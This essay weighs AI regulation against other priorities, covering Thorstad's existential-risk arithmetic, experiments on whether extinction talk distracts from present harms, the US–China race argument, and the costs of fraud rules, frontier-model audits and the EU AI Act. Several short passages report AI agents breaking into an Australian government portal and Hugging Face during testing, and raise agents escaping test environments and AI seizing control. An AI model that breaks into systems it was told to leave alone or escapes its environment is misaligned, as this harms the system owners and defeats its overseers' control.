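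An earlier version of the research, Dow, Philipson and colleagues' *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, seems more favourable to the appeal to worse problems. It argues that because "an individual cannot die twice", people will not waste resources on any cause of death but the most immediate. That would be right if people knew which cause would kill them first, but when they face only probabilities, protection against each cause keeps some value. The economist Chang adds that different kinds of protection complement one another only under certain conditions, and can otherwise become substitutes. This is easiest to imagine when the same income has to pay for both.

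A background risk of death affects what people would pay to remove another danger less than it affects their chances of survival. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of dying from something else, would spend all her money later if she survived, and doesn't care what happens to it if she dies. The background risk halves the benefit of removing the other danger, but it also halves the chance that she will ever use her money, so she would pay just as much as she would without the background risk. If she wants to leave money to her children, the money keeps some value even if she dies, so she would pay less.

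Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, find that under reasonable assumptions a background risk of death lowers what people will pay to reduce another risk of death. The effect can be substantial when the background risk is large, but is negligible when it is small. They conclude that ignoring background risk is unlikely to cause much error in most uses of the value of a statistical life.

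In a 2019 paper, Martin and Pindyck modelled pandemics that kill part of the population alongside separate disasters that reduce everyone's consumption. They found that preventing future pandemics was worth more than 10% of consumption, and that a good part of this value came from the threat of the economic disasters. The threat of a war that would ruin the economy without killing everyone could therefore raise the value of AI safeguards that save lives.

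### Thorstad's argument from background risk

Thorstad argues that the argument about fatal threats also applies to humanity's whole future. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) reports his conclusion that people who become more pessimistic about existential risk should become much less enthusiastic about reducing it. Most people would expect the opposite, since a bigger risk seems more important to reduce.

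The Oxford blog Practical Ethics describes his simplest model. Every century is worth *v* if humanity survives it, and every century has the same chance *r* of extinction. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r* on average, which is *v* for this century plus the value of all the later ones that people may reach. If *r* is 20%, that comes to 5*v*, and if *r* is 1%, it comes to 100*v*. A measure that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so it is worth

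*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century, whether the risk was 20% or 1%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the survivors can expect a shorter future, and these two effects cancel out.

A higher estimate of total risk lowers the value of a measure more if the measure removes a fixed amount of risk. If a safeguard lowers this century's risk by two percentage points, it is worth half a century when the total risk is 4% in every century, but only a tenth of a century when the total is 20%.

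Small risks also build up over very long periods. *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*, a reply to Thorstad, illustrates Thorstad's point with a 0.001% chance of extinction every thousand years, which would leave humanity with less than a one-in-20,000 chance of surviving a billion years. According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's work on these calculations, people who hope to protect the distant future would have to cut the risk per century to about one in a million to gain even a one-in-a-hundred-million better chance of humanity surviving for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%.

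The main reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity is passing through a short period of high risk, after which the risk will be extremely low. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, surviving this century is worth about 10,000*v*, and eliminating the 20% risk is worth about 2,000*v*. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's article says he accepts that reducing existential risk could be overwhelmingly valuable if the hypothesis were true. He considers three arguments for the hypothesis and finds none convincing.

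A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum version of Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* offered a reason to expect lower risks later. As people become richer and cleverer, they should spend more on staying alive, until further safety costs more than it is worth. But growth can also bring more dangerous technology, so the risk may not fall far enough.

Thorstad's conclusion also requires considerable confidence that the time of perils hypothesis is false. In the example above, someone who gives the hypothesis a 1% chance should value removing this century's risk at about 20*v*, far above his limit of one century's value. The hypothesis would add less than *v* only if its chance of being true were below one in 2,000.

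Economists usually include background extinction risk by adding it to the discount rate, the rate at which they reduce the value of future benefits. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that acknowledging extinction risk can therefore reduce the incentive to prevent it. But the effect of risks other than AI may be small. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) judges that these risks combined are several orders of magnitude lower than the risk from AI. If they left humanity an expected 5,000 years, for example, they would add only 0.02 percentage points to a yearly discount rate of 2%.

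Thorstad's argument is strongest against people who justify work on existential risk by appealing to trillions of future lives. Jones's main estimate and Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending do not depend on those lives, so a high risk of extinction in the year 3000 would not weaken either.

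## Whether acting on AI weakens the response to other threats

Action on AI could weaken the response to other threats by taking attention, money and staff that climate policy or arms control needs. An AI rule could also directly worsen another danger, for example by helping a rival country gain a military lead.

### An experiment with headlines

The best-known worry about attention is that talk of catastrophic AI risk draws it away from present AI harms, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A British House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

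*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the hypothesis between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

Participants in three of the groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between the groups that read them. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten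 years, and how much it would matter.

| Rating | Experiment | Effect of the extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | February | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | May | +0.36 | No |
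| | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | May | −0.42 | Just missed |
| | June | +0.11 | No |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance alone.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but mostly did not make them take present harms less seriously. The exception was a 0.42-point fall in May, which is the best evidence for the distraction hypothesis. The June experiment, with 4,800 people, did not replicate it. Its published p-value implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the effect, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

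The article's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes and Gilardi repeat its claim in their introduction and discussion, but at the end of their results they say only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones.

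Participants in all the groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to involve the public in AI governance, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If these campaigns lead few people to act, they probably don't draw many away from other causes.

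The experiments provide less evidence about war and climate change. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article concentrates on three of the 19 outcomes they measured, all of them about AI. Their results are therefore evidence against the fear that talk of extinction distracts people from biased algorithms. Testing Richards and colleagues' fear that it draws attention away from climate change and nuclear war would require different evidence.

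Five headlines also can't show how years of coverage affect legislatures, newsrooms and foundations. Even if readers can worry about two threats at once, front-page space and foundation budgets are limited, so giving more to AI can leave less for other threats. Legislators might also respond to what they expect voters or donors to reward, even if voters' worries haven't changed.

### Worry and attention during the pandemic

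Much of this debate draws on the theory of a "finite pool of worry", which holds that people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat leaves less for the others. WRVO's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022) credits the term to the Princeton professor Elke Weber. COVID-19 gave researchers an unusually good chance to test the theory, because people almost everywhere gained a huge new worry within weeks.

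Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19.

*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), a research poster that Weber co-wrote, found that people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism as COVID-19 spread but were no less worried about them. Oleg Smirnov of Stony Brook University and his team also found less attention to climate change on Twitter, WRVO reported. A later study of almost 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, notes that surveys tend to support a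 finite pool of attention more than a finite pool of worry.

*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, calls the evidence mixed and cites studies in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival theory that worry about one danger spreads to others.

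The pandemic closed schools and killed people's relatives, so it was a much harsher test than AI is likely to be of whether a new threat reduces concern about others. If it barely reduced British concern about the climate, news about AI probably won't reduce it much either. Steady concern also matters for policy. In *Credible Threat*, people who saw a greater threat from the coronavirus or from climate change were more willing to support government research on that threat, though this is only a correlation.

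But governments have limited time and attention. A minister who is as worried about the climate as ever may still put off a climate bill because work on AI has taken up the time. The pandemic studies make it unlikely that AI would stop the public caring about other threats, and rather more plausible that it would delay work on them.

### Legislative time and staff

A direct test would compare the hearings, bills and staff hours that a legislature gives to climate change or arms control before and after it takes up AI. The recent history of the US Congress provides rougher evidence. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation, so major AI laws can hardly have crowded out its laws on other threats, although hearings and failed bills still take time.

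Some of the American effort has gone into preventing AI rules, which also takes lawyers' and legislators' time. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an order to limit state regulation and had the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of the same laws.

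Whether AI work takes staff from other threats depends on how a government pays for it. In *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand the most advanced models. If Congress pays for new specialists, work on other threats loses little. If an agency instead studies future AI risks by reassigning the people who protect power stations from hackers, it weakens its defences against a present danger.

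### The argument from rivalry with China

The second objection is that AI rules slow a country down and so give a dangerous advantage to a rival that does not slow down. This objection would apply even if governments had unlimited time and money.

Trump made this argument in September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Trump said the United States is leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He accepted that some regulation was needed, but thought people were warning about things that won't happen and that winning would help deal with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

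The White House had already applied the argument to American states. According to FedScoop, it said differing state laws would hold back innovation and weaken the country's "ability to lead in the global AI race". Its framework says state laws must not go against a national strategy to achieve "global AI dominance", as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that in November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI. The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* quotes him as saying "globalist" instead of "robust". If he said "globalist", he may oppose only international regulation, and not strict American laws as "robust" would imply. In both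 versions he also said that AI has some bad elements that need very careful management.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose this view but set out its assumptions more fully than politicians do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. The case for racing to build it first rests on four assumptions:

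1. AGI is possible soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.
3. A country's security depends heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing, or is likely to.

If all four are true, a country that holds back alone risks domination by its rival, and a safety rule that delays it by six months could be worse than the accident the rule prevents. Some supporters of racing add that a lead is good for safety. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to make AI safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply to him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that this works only if the leading country wants to use its lead that way and the rival doesn't start a war before falling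 too far behind.

### The reply that racing raises catastrophic risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show where they disagree. Two countries each decide whether to race, and each outcome gets a score for how well it serves a country's own interests. The scores are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
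| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After also doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

The second row lowers the score for a race because of its risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, including AI that seizes control, people who misuse AI that obeys them, and a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Making AI follow instructions would prevent only the first of these. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems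 before the next.

A race could also make nuclear war more likely. AI might locate submarines and missile launchers that had been safe because nobody could find them, or speed up military decisions so much that leaders had no time to talk to each other. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But a government that merely feared losing its weapons might fire them sooner in a crisis.

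The consideration in the third row makes winning less valuable. A country that is slightly ahead may have no decisive advantage and may not stay ahead for long. AI companies are generally thought to reach only level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, so a rival state could steal their best models.

Even in the third row, racing is never the worse choice. Both options score 3 if the rival holds back, and racing scores 1 against 0 if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on a country being able to influence what its rival does. If racing is certain to provoke the rival into racing too, it scores 1. Holding back is then better if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will also hold back, because a one-in-three chance of scoring 3 is worth 1. This calculation treats the scores as real quantities, so it only illustrates the reasoning. Dung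 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens.

Much therefore depends on China. Rendall and colleagues argue that neither its statements nor its behaviour suggest a race to superintelligence, and that much of the race talk comes from American technology companies with an interest in it. Other critics are suspicious of the companies' talk of catastrophe for the same reason, but the companies' interest doesn't prove either claim false. The US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. In November 2026, however, it moved to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in several other countries, Business Standard reports. Slowing a competitor is one of the two main things that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect a racing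 country to do.

The two papers share two authors, so they are not independent, and neither measures how much a particular rule slows AI development. They give good reasons to doubt that developing AI faster always makes a country safer, but they don't show that a country could safely stop while its rival continued.

### Rules on fraud, incident reporting and product safety

The race argument is about the most advanced models, so its strength against any rule depends on how much that rule delays them. A rule that makes banks check for cloned voices hardly delays them. The White House is committed to winning the race, and it evidently doesn't think fraud laws will make it lose. According to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the administration's framework includes protection against AI-enabled scams and would let states keep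 enforcing laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers.

Developers of advanced models do bear the duty to report serious incidents, but writing a report needn't delay the next model. If a company spends $1 billion on a model and $2 million on reports about it, the reports add 0.2% to the cost. They could also give national security agencies some of the understanding the White House wants them to have. A more serious objection is that a rival might steal the reports and learn about weaknesses in American systems, which is a reason to store the reports securely and limit what companies publish.

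Product safety is the hardest of the three because the term covers so much. A safety standard for hospital software would have little effect on the race, whereas a law that kept every new model off the market until a regulator approved it could have a large one. Liability falls in between. According to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026), the framework warns against vague standards and open-ended liability. A company that can't tell what it might be liable for may delay even a safe product, so a law that names the required tests should slow development less than one that only demands "reasonable" safety.

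Much of the American complaint about AI regulation is that there could be fifty sets of state rules. The Washington Examiner editorial *Trump’s unified approach is the right AI regulatory path* supports federal regulation over a patchwork of state laws, citing an expected AI arms race with China. One national law on incident reporting would meet that objection.

Some people stretch the race argument further than this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has used competition with China to argue against rules on the use of copyrighted material. Anyone who makes this kind of argument should have to say how much delay the rule would cause and why that delay would change who leads.

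The reply to the race argument gives little support to these rules either. A country could eliminate voice-cloning fraud and still race recklessly towards superintelligence. Incident reports are more closely connected to the race, because racing encourages secrecy and reports counter it.

### Measures that reduce several threats

Some measures avoid the conflict because they protect against both AI and other dangers. Cyber defence is the clearest example. Better security makes it harder for criminals to shut down a hospital, for a foreign army to disrupt a nuclear command system, and for an AI agent to break into computers it was told to leave alone. It also makes advanced models harder to steal, so supporters of the AI race should want it as much as opponents do. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal and Hugging Face, which shows the need for better security.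 It is less certain how much new defences would help, because AI improves both attack and defence, and nobody yet knows which will gain more.

Stronger defences could even be dangerous. Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors have proposed that countries deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if such projects became immune to hacking, countries could only threaten to bomb the data centres. This is more a problem for the deterrence plan than for ordinary cyber defence, since securing a hospital's records does not make war more likely.

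Rivals can also share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted the other to launch a missile by accident, and Rendall and colleagues argue that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. One weakness of the comparison is that a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful to an army, whereas a permissive action link doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

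Crisis channels between governments require even less of AI developers. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to create one for urgent communication about AI incidents, although they still had details to settle when they met in November. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. The channel would therefore reduce both an AI risk and the risk of war without slowing anyone's research. But leaders need time to make the call, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that faster military decisions could take that time away. The channel would be more useful if both countries also agreed to keep people in charge of any decision to strike back.

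## Whether particular measures against smaller AI harms are worth their cost

Governments rarely know enough to tell whether a measure against a smaller AI harm is worth its cost. They have good figures on fraud but few on the measures against it. For the European Union's rules on high-risk AI, they have detailed cost estimates but hardly any figures for the benefits.

### Fraud and cybercrime

Victims reported $20.877 billion of losses from online crime to the FBI for 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). About 85% of this was fraud. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, lists investment scams as the most costly type, at $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment, is second at $3 billion.

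Only about 4% of the total losses are known to involve AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time and found more than 22,000, with losses of $893 million. The FBI thinks the true figure may be higher, and victims often can't tell whether a voice or message came from a machine. People over 60 bore about 37% of all losses, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts older adults' share of the AI-related losses at $352 million, or 39%. So far, AI fraud doesn't fall much more heavily on older people than other online fraud does.

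Many victims never report a crime. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The federation apparently multiplied all the FBI's figures by the same factor, so its estimate is not independent evidence of AI's share of the losses.

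The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how much cybercrime the FBI will record in later years:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These are the median expert's figures. With rapid progress, the experts also saw a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion in 2031. The median forecasts for the two scenarios differ by $24 billion in that year, more than all the losses reported for 2025. Many of the experts expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to drive the increase. Even so, both median forecasts imply slower growth than between 2022 and 2025, when reported losses grew by about 27% a year. Losses would need to grow by 22% a year to reach $70 billion by 2031, and by 14% a year to reach $46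 billion.

There is much less evidence on what reduces these losses. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI warned more than 8,000 victims and by its own account saved them over $500 million, according to HCC's *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*. That is about $62,000 per person, so the programme would be worthwhile if it cost less than that for each victim. Finding the victims takes investigators' time, but probably not $62,000 worth for each one. The savings figure is the least certain part of this calculation, because the FBI had to estimate how much more people would have lost without the warning.

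The FBI's figures also give a rough check on the hypothetical rule requiring banks to look for cloned voices, which would cost $10 million a year. Of the $893 million, $632 million was investment fraud, leaving $261 million for all other AI-related crime, including calls in a relative's cloned voice. To break even, the rule would have to prevent about 4% of that $261 million. To prevent $30 million, as the earlier example supposed, it would have to stop more than 11%, which is a lot for one rule. If criminals who can't get past the bank's check switch to text messages, counting blocked calls would overstate the saving.

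A measure that works against fraud in general avoids some of this uncertainty. A bank that delays a suspicious transfer for a day protects the customer whether or not the criminal used AI, so estimates of the measure's benefit can count savings from the whole $21 billion of reported losses. The case for such measures was already good before AI, and the panel's forecasts strengthen it.

### Incident reports and audits

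California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for the companies that build the most advanced AI. The laws apply to "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The laws cover harms far smaller than a global catastrophe. California's, for example, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

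Illinois is the only one of the three states that also requires audits. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to describe how well they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks and to recommend improvements (DLA Piper, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their methods work. It compares the audits to those the EU already requires of large online platforms.

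Incident reports are supposed to let others learn from a failure. If one company's agents escape from a test environment, its competitors can check whether theirs could do the same. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026). LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), says the frameworks must also cover risks from a company's own use of its models. That matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while working for a customer. But the reports go to state officials, so other companies will learn little unless the officials pass the lessons on.

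A more basic weakness of the audits is that the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial audits, and may prefer a lenient one. Publishing the frameworks helps a little, because outsiders can see which companies have promised least.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and harm to open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. The two companies would have to pay to comply, so their support suggests that they expect the cost to be bearable. They might also support the bill if they thought it would burden their competitors more.

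Nobody knows yet what the audits will achieve, because the first are not due until 2028. Reports should be cheap, because a company writes one only after a failure that it has to investigate anyway. Annual audits cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so they need a stronger justification.

### A break-even calculation for the audits

When there is no evidence of a measure's effect, one way to judge it is to estimate the share of the harm it would have to prevent to cover its cost. That share may be so low that almost any effect would be enough, or so high that no audit could prevent that much harm.

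No one has carried out these audits yet, so their cost has to be estimated. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission put an audit of a company's quality controls at €1,000 to €2,000 a day. If ten developers are covered and each pays for 1,000 days of auditing a year at the higher price, each spends €2 million on audits. If each also spends €8 million on its own staff's time and on following the auditor's advice, the total is €100 million a year, treated here as $100 million for simplicity. The daily price comes from the Commission, and the other numbers are assumptions meant to err on the high side.

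For the harm, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies a chance of roughly 3% a year, in the next few years, of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. If the event does $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is 3% of that, or $3 billion a year. The audits then break even if they prevent

$100 million / $3 billion = 3.3%

of the harm, or one such event in thirty.

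However, 50 deaths and $100 billion are very different amounts of harm. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, 50 deaths count as a loss of $500 million, and 3% of that is only $15 million a year. The result therefore depends on how many of the panel's events would be of the expensive kind:

| Events that do $100 billion of damage (the rest kill 50 people) | Expected loss per year | Share the audits must prevent |
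|---|---|---|
| All | $3 billion | 3.3% |
| One in ten | $314 million | 32% |
| None | $15 million | More than 100% |

In the last row, the audits would cost almost seven times as much as all the harm they were meant to prevent. In the first row, they would be well worth their cost if they had any real effect. An annual check on paperwork seems unlikely to prevent a third of such events, the share in the middle row, although an audit that made a company fix its security might come closer.

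The calculation leaves out several things. Some of the events would involve AI that none of the ten developers had built. If half did, the audits would have to prevent twice as large a share of the remaining events to justify their cost. In the audits' favor, the panel's thresholds are minimums, so some events would do more harm than the table shows. The audits might also prevent incidents that fall below the panel's thresholds but meet California's definition, such as a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage and kills nobody. A legislator who knew how likely such attacks were could make a much better estimate.

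### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act deals more directly with everyday harms. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety feature in a medical device. Developers must use suitable data, keep records, explain the system to its users, and make it accurate, robust and possible for people to oversee. The idea is that if a company has to test its hiring software on representative data, it will find out before selling the software that it rejects women.

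When it proposed the Act in 2021, the Commission expected the duties on data, records and information to cost up to about €10,000 for each new system. It then cut this to between €6,000 and €7,000, because careful companies do some of the work anyway. That is about 4% of the €170,000 it assumed an average system costs to develop. Its estimate for the whole EU was €100 million to €500 million by 2025, plus about €100 million for checking compliance, which comes to at most about €1.30 per resident.

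Critics said these figures left out the largest expense. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said including this cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such a system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000. That figure drew on a study by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, which replied that it was too high (CEPS, 2021).

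| Expense | Estimate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data, records and information | €6,000–7,000 per system | Developer |
| Outside review of the documents, where required | €3,000–7,500 per system | Developer |
| Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year | Each user |
| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | Developer that has none |

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance comes to €401,400, so the critics' figure is about right for a company's first-year costs if it starts from nothing and pays the top price. The figure is too high for a company that already has such a system, as makers of medical devices generally do. CEPS adds that later products cost less because the procedures are already in place.

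Human oversight may cost more in total, although it attracted less argument. The Commission left it out of its overall figure because users, not developers, pay for it. If 50 employers buy the same hiring program and each spends €5,000 a year overseeing it, together they spend €250,000 a year, far more than the developer's €7,000. The additional cost is smaller, though probably not zero, because some of those employers would have had a person check the results anyway.

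Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that the Commission had assumed a wage of €32 an hour, which is low for people who understand both AI and the law. Tripling the wage would raise the €7,000 to €21,000, or about 12% of the cost of an average system. That would hurt a company but probably not stop it from selling a useful product. The share of systems that count as high-risk is a larger uncertainty. The Commission assumed 5% to 15%, and if the true share were 30%, the highest estimate would double.

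Figures for the benefits are much harder to find. The Commission expected less discrimination, fewer injuries and more public trust, but its section on safety contains no estimate of how many deaths, injuries or accidents the Act would prevent. It cites a parliamentary study's estimate that common European rules would add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030. That estimate is mostly about the advantages of one set of rules over many national ones, and it doesn't show that the rules protect anyone.

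As a rough comparison, if a scandal like the Dutch tax authority's false accusations of fraud cost 20,000 families €30,000 each, the loss would be €600 million, which equals the top of the Commission's estimate for one year. The Act would pay for itself if it prevented one scandal of that size, or many smaller ones, every year. No one knows whether it will, because the duties have not yet applied to anyone.

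### The 2026 delay

The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start applying in August 2026. A month earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The main reasons it gives are that the technical standards, official guidance and national enforcement authorities were late, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than lawmakers thought was justified.

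Standards affect the cost because they specify which tests are good enough. Without them, every developer has to pay lawyers and engineers to guess what a regulator will accept, and may have to repeat the work once the standard comes out. So the same duty can fail the cost-benefit test in 2026 and pass it in 2028. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, made much the same case for the delay. The association has an obvious interest in later deadlines, but anyone could check that the standards were missing.

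During the 16-month delay, however, employers can keep using hiring software that nobody has had to test under the Act, and the applicants it wrongly rejects get no compensation from the companies' savings. Nobody measured how much discrimination the duties would prevent, so nobody can tell whether those savings outweigh the harm to applicants.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the delay, would have let the rules start early if the standards were ready. Caroli's *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* pointed out that this gave companies a reason to delay the standards. The final regulation removes that incentive by setting fixed dates, although a company may still hope that another late standard will postpone the rules again.

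Lawmakers also made the duties lighter. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which was previously open only to the very smallest. eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* reports that simpler documentation for smaller companies should save €225 million a year. If so, the Commission's original estimate was probably too low, because €225 million is nearly half the most it expected all companies to spend on compliance. The two figures may not cover the same duties, but the comparison is still a good reason to treat official cost estimates with caution.

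The same regulation bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The harm is plain, and a ban on apps sold to make such material doesn't need a technical standard first. The ban is harder to apply to general-purpose image generators, because it covers them only if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and their developers will again want to know what counts as adequate.

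### Objections to early regulation

Many of the harms are already illegal. Fraud is a crime with or without AI, and employers may not discriminate, whether they use software or not. Yet when the Commission asked in 2020, only 16% of small and medium-sized companies and 2% of academic institutions thought existing law was sufficient. The respondents had chosen to answer, so these shares don't represent companies or academic institutions in general. A stronger argument for new rules is that a law does little if nobody can detect violations. A rejected applicant can hardly prove that a program discriminated if the developer kept no records. This is a good argument for record-keeping but not for a new offence of "AI fraud", because the police already have the law they need and mostly lack the means to find the criminals.

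Early rules can also require the wrong thing. The EU's Data Act of 2023 required a safe way to stop smart contracts for data sharing, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically. Blockchain developers objected that public blockchains are built so that nobody can stop them. In a 2025 staff document, the European Commission proposed deleting the rule and reported that many of the people it consulted considered the rule premature. The EU could remove it fairly easily because few companies had used it. A wrong rule on hiring software would be harder to undo after thousands of employers had bought products designed to satisfy it.

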